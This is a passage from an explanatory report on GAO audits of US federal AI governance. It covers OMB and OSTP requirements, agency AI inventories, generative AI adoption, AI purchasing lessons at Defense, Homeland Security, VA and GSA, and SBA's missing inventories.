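GAO's recommendation to OSTP was only to tell agencies which of them had to report on their powers to regulate AI. Order 13859 gave certain duties to "implementing agencies" and let the heads of a White House committee on AI decide which agencies those were. OSTP, which helps lead the committee, told GAO that 14 of the 23 agencies qualified.

OSTP refused and gave GAO three reasons in November 2023. It said that the draft report ignored order 14110 and OMB's related draft memorandum, and that the implementing agencies were the committee's members and knew they were members. It also pointed out that order 13859 did not require it to notify anyone.

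GAO acknowledged that OSTP was right about the text of the order, and added order 14110 to the report. But OSTP's argument about membership is weak, because the earlier order defines implementing agencies by the work they do, as determined by the committee's heads. One agency told GAO that it was "likely" an implementing agency, and two did not know whether they were. OSTP had no record of having notified them.

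FedScoop reported that OSTP still disagreed with the recommendation when GAO revisited the subject in a later report, and that GAO still considered it warranted. Order 13859 and M-21-06 both remained in effect after the 2025 rescissions, so the question of which agencies must comply is still unresolved.

### What the 2025 rules dropped, kept and added

As of July 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements, which came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Of these, 51 applied to agencies in general, 15 to OMB, 10 to the Commerce Department and its AI advisory committee, nine to OSTP, five to the National Science Foundation, three to the General Services Administration and one to the Executive Office of the President.

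The total overstates the work required. For example, one of OSTP's nine requirements is to provide advisers to a national council on the American workforce. The council no longer exists, but the order that created the requirement remains in force.

The new administration rescinded order 14110 but kept several Biden-era requirements. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer, as the order had required. They must also still publish inventories and put extra safeguards on their most consequential uses of AI. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, and M-25-21 merged them into one category, "high-impact AI".

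OMB dropped some protections in the process. Agencies no longer have a separate duty to assess how a system affects fairness, or to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable. They must still watch for violations of civil rights law. The AI in Government Act still requires OMB's guidance to identify ways to address discrimination, and OMB must next update that guidance by April 2027.

Other duties were new or had new deadlines. Large agencies had to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI by September 30, 2025. All agencies covered by M-25-21 had to adopt a policy on generative AI by December 29, 2025. Order 14319 added the neutrality rule for language models. Under that rule, a vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem may have to pay for shutting the model down.

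### Safeguards for high-impact AI

M-25-21 leaves each agency to decide which of its AI uses are high-impact. The test is whether a use could significantly affect matters such as people's privacy or their access to benefits and services. According to GAO's summary, an agency with such a use must:

- test the system before deployment, and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs, and includes an independent review
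- monitor the system for harm, and train the people who operate it
- keep human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies often buy AI without getting access to its code or data. They must then test it another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results.

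Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they followed these practices. If a use of AI does not comply, the agency must safely stop it. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers or say that it has none.

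These written safeguards are substantial, but as with facial recognition, they depend on agencies knowing what systems they use. Agencies may also use the inventory to document their compliance to OMB. The 15 open inventory recommendations therefore matter more than their clerical wording suggests.

OMB's guidance also has gaps on privacy. In a March 2026 report, for which Wright's colleague Marisol Cruz Cain is the contact, GAO compared the guidance with 10 privacy challenges that experts identified. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed only two: the need for a more skilled workforce, and the ability to expand AI use quickly while protecting privacy. GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or share more information on the remaining challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO listed both recommendations as open.

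## Generative AI, AI purchasing and the Small Business Administration

GAO's July 2025 report on generative AI, which Wright led with Walsh, used as its main data the inventories that GAO had asked agencies to correct. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey had asked GAO to describe what agencies were doing with the technology. The audit ran from June 2024 to July 2025, and the administration changed about halfway through.

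### Growth in reported uses

GAO chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported generative AI uses and counted the entries in the 2023 and 2024 inventories of 11 of them. The twelfth, the Department of Defense, does not have to publish an inventory, but its officials answered questions about obstacles and policies.

| Uses reported by the 11 agencies | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 571 | 1,110 |
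| Generative AI | 32 | 282 |
| Generative AI as a share of all AI | 6% | 25% |

Generative AI accounted for nearly half of the increase in total reported AI uses. Seven of the 11 agencies reported generative AI uses in 2023, and all but NASA did in 2024.

Of the 282 uses, 56 percent were not yet running. In 84 cases, an agency had only identified a need and written down the purpose and basic requirements. In another 75, it was still buying or developing the system. The remaining 123 were in testing, in operation or retired. GAO wrote in its short public summary that agencies' use of generative AI had increased ninefold, which is too strong because the count includes many plans.

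About 61 percent of the generative uses supported agencies' internal work, such as drafting text, finding information and summarizing reports. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, listed a coding assistant for its software developers. Among the uses that involved the public more directly, the immigration service was developing a system to translate documents, and VA was working on one to produce summary reports from medical images.

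GAO again found duplicate entries and empty fields in the data, and nine of the 11 agencies still had an open recommendation from 2023 to fix their inventories. VA did not check GAO's list of the department's generative AI uses in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of the entries. NASA and the Energy Department said a clearer definition of research in the 2024 instructions had lowered their total number of reported AI uses.

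GAO judged the data good enough for a general overview, which seems right. Duplicates could hardly explain a rise from 32 to 282, although better reporting might explain part of it. But GAO chose agencies because they had generative AI, so the growth rate does not apply to the whole government.

### Obstacles, but no recommendations

Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption. They cited the many rules on cybersecurity, privacy and technology purchases. VA officials, for instance, said privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies, which makes it harder to work together on generative AI's risks.

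GAO reported these views but did not test whether the rules were too strict. Some of the rules exist to prevent harms that the same officials worried about. Five agencies cited biased or false outputs as a problem, and Defense officials feared that a model could combine unclassified facts from its training data into classified information.

Eight agencies also had trouble getting computing power or other technical resources, seven lacked funding, and six struggled to hire or train experts. Three agencies described delays while commercial products went through the government's security approval process for cloud services.

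Eleven of the 12 agencies had guidelines on appropriate use of generative AI, and all 12 restricted it in some way. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, let staff use commercial tools only with public information. Such limits are hard to enforce if an agency cannot tell which tools its employees use, as GAO had found in its facial recognition audits.

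GAO made no recommendations in the report, so none of the 12 agencies had to send GAO a statement of planned action, and GAO has no recommendations to track. The only evidence of whether the agencies overcame these obstacles is indirect, such as later inventories or the generative AI policies that M-25-21 required by the end of 2025. Officials at all 12 agencies said they were working to meet that memorandum's requirements.

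According to Fed Gov Today's summary of her podcast interview that August, Wright explained why agencies should tie their adoption of AI to their missions, and why governing it well takes legal, privacy, procurement and technical staff. She also discussed how the speed of the technology was testing existing policy. Agencies are not required to report back on this informal advice, but OMB's memorandum M-25-22 directs them to bring together a similar mix of experts when they buy AI.

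### Thirteen AI purchases

More than half of the 12 agencies were mainly buying generative AI rather than building it, so how well they buy it matters a great deal. Russell and Wright examined agencies' AI purchasing in their April 2026 report. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies in depth, including 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. It also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department.

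| Agency | Purchase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Maven | Find possible targets in imagery for people to assess |
| Defense | Cyclops | Improve targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle |
| Defense | Project Linchpin | Build and test AI infrastructure |
| Defense | NIPRGPT | Provide a chatbot for staff |
| Homeland Security | Advanced Network Anomaly Alerting | Detect unusual activity on networks |
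| Homeland Security | Geospatial Damage Assessments | Find disaster damage in aerial images |
| Homeland Security | Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities | Help draft plans to reduce disaster risks |
| Homeland Security | TSA PreCheck Touchless Identity Solution | Compare travelers' faces at airports |
| VA | Automated Decision Support | Help assess benefits claims |
| VA | Persyst | Help detect seizures |
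| VA | SoKat | Look for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers |
| GSA | USAi | Give agencies access to several companies' chatbots |
| GSA | Maintenance system chatbot | Answer questions about facilities |

GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they do not represent federal AI buying in general. Three of them are no longer in use. VA retired SoKat in January 2023, before it went into production, and Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that it had retired both disaster tools.

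Some of the purchases began with an agency's need and others with a vendor's offer. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but the contract may have no terms about AI. GAO warned that this raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

### A damage assessment tool at FEMA

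The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, bought one of the retired disaster tools to speed up its response to natural disasters. The tool identified damaged structures in aerial images of a disaster area, so that officials could see which places needed more attention.

The first problem was that FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the system's results with other federal agencies or with states. Officials told GAO that sharing such results would be key to disaster recovery as AI takes on a larger role.

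The second problem was accuracy. FEMA staff found that the model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They also expected it to make more mistakes in regions that looked different from those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document what they said.

FEMA then chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. GAO noted that FEMA staff elsewhere in the country could use the same contract without learning what their colleagues had found. If anything, a written record is more important now that the tool has been retired, because the people who remember its faults may move to other work before FEMA buys something similar.

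### Six recurring difficulties

GAO identified difficulties that most of the five agencies it interviewed had raised and grouped the most common into six areas. It then confirmed that all five had experienced each one. Because GAO selected for common difficulties, the unanimous result is less striking than it looks, but the examples are specific and often costly.

Officials need data scientists and engineers to write requirements, compare bids and check a vendor's work. The VA team buying the benefits claims system struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too few technical experts.

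FEMA learned that an agency has to settle who owns the data and who may use the results before it signs a contract. The Maven team held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers, program staff and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterward.

VA leaders said that awarding a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years. Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but they may have to accept its terms. FEMA bought its planning tool this way and then could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve it.

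The Department of Defense first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed, so they wrote more detailed requirements into later contracts.

**Testing.** Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined universal tests for AI exist, because the systems vary so much. GSA runs its own tests of the models on USAi, partly to see whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. The Maven team gave several vendors small contracts to try out their systems before committing to larger ones.

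One company proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI for the XM-30, which would have totaled more than $500 million a year on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal. Project Linchpin officials said buyers tend to budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running.

OMB's memo M-25-22 addresses all six areas, but mostly in general terms. For example, it directs agencies to assemble teams of experts, which does little to help an agency that has no experts.

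### The recommendation to share lessons

Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. OMB said in M-25-22 that agencies should share what they learn, including useful contract language, through an online repository run by GSA. But the four agencies in the detailed review were not systematically collecting lessons, which their officials said was because no policy required it. GAO checked the departmental AI policies and found no such requirement.

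VA dropped the SoKat system because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra expense. The officials responsible did not write down what they had learned, although VA had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention.

GAO made the same recommendation to Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA. Each should change its policies so that officials must collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to the repository. All four concurred, but their replies differed in substance:

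- Homeland Security said it would add a section on lessons learned to its AI purchasing guide, and revise other policies as needed, by July 31, 2026.
- VA said it would first work out how to collect the lessons and then update its policies, by August 1, 2026.
- GSA said it had a plan, but gave no details or date in its letter.
- Defense wrote only that it concurred.

GAO still listed all four recommendations as open on July 14, 2026, but the target dates for Homeland Security and VA had not yet passed. Whether the two agencies met them is unconfirmed. Even if Homeland Security finished its guide on time, GAO might not close the recommendation, because GAO asked for a requirement and a guide may only offer advice.

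The recommendation is sensible but modest. Agencies could use a shared repository to find good contract clauses and learn about weak products, but it cannot supply data scientists or lower a vendor's prices.

VA officials had told GAO that standard government-wide contract language would help them hold vendors responsible for information security. GSA has since acted on this problem by issuing an AI contract clause in the fall of 2026, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Some earlier commenters were relieved to see the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. The clause does not satisfy GAO's recommendation to GSA, which concerns collecting and sharing lessons.

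### Missing inventories at the Small Business Administration

LaFountain's May 2026 report on the Small Business Administration (SBA) again addresses the problem of agencies that do not account for their AI, but most of it is about how AI might help small firms win federal contracts and research awards. GAO convened 11 experts, who suggested uses such as finding suitable contractors, checking proposals for missing items and detecting fraud.

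The experts also described risks. For example, the main federal contractor database leaves out firms that have not registered, so an AI tool that relied on it could overlook newcomers to government work. Two of the 11 experts worked on government business at OpenAI and the chipmaker Intel, which have an interest in wider use of AI, but some panel members said that ordinary automation would sometimes be enough.

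Agencies had adopted little of this. Officials at all four small business contracting offices that GAO interviewed said they did not use AI. One agency had built an AI tool for market research but could not afford to maintain it. Project Linchpin officials had said that buyers overlook such costs.

SBA published no AI inventory for any year from 2021 through 2024, although it had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loan programs. The tool estimated the risk of fraud in loan forgiveness applications and automatically cleared those it rated low risk. Officials told GAO they had believed SBA had nothing it needed to report for the first three years. They missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

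SBA had less excuse for not publishing an inventory in 2024. By then it had a form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency and an internal list of 21 uses. It had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and no one had documented the key decisions.

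In March 2025, SBA paused all its AI uses while new leaders reviewed them. It later began seven small projects, including some in cybersecurity and one to test whether AI could help report fraud. SBA posted its first public inventory, for 2025, on March 12, 2026. The deadline had been in late January, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

The inventory listed seven uses with 2025 operational dates. But officials told GAO these were at an early stage and had no end users yet, so they considered the pause still in effect in April 2026. A reader of the inventory could easily conclude that SBA was further along than it was.

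GAO's one recommendation was that SBA establish policies and procedures for meeting the inventory requirements, define who is responsible, and document its main decisions. This goes further than asking for the missing inventories, because written procedures and records would remain when staff leave. SBA agreed, though its officials had said in February 2026 that they were still deciding how to fill the roles.

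GAO listed the recommendation as open on May 5, the day after publication, and no later action by SBA is confirmed. H.R. 8664, a bill in Congress on this recommendation, would require SBA to submit a plan. The agency's next yearly inventory will be a better test, because SBA has already promised an inventory once and not delivered it.

### Responsible AI at Defense

Other GAO teams also found gaps in AI management in 2026. Cruz Cain's March report called for fuller OMB guidance on privacy. In October, GAO reported on how the Defense Department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make military systems safe and trustworthy enough for troops to adopt quickly. The department counted 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and a strategy issued that January called for faster adoption.

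*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing the policy had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. GAO recommended that the department's chief digital and AI officer address the staffing needs and set out roles and a meeting schedule for the group that discusses problems with responsible AI.

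GAO went a step further and asked Congress to consider directing Defense to carry out its earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.
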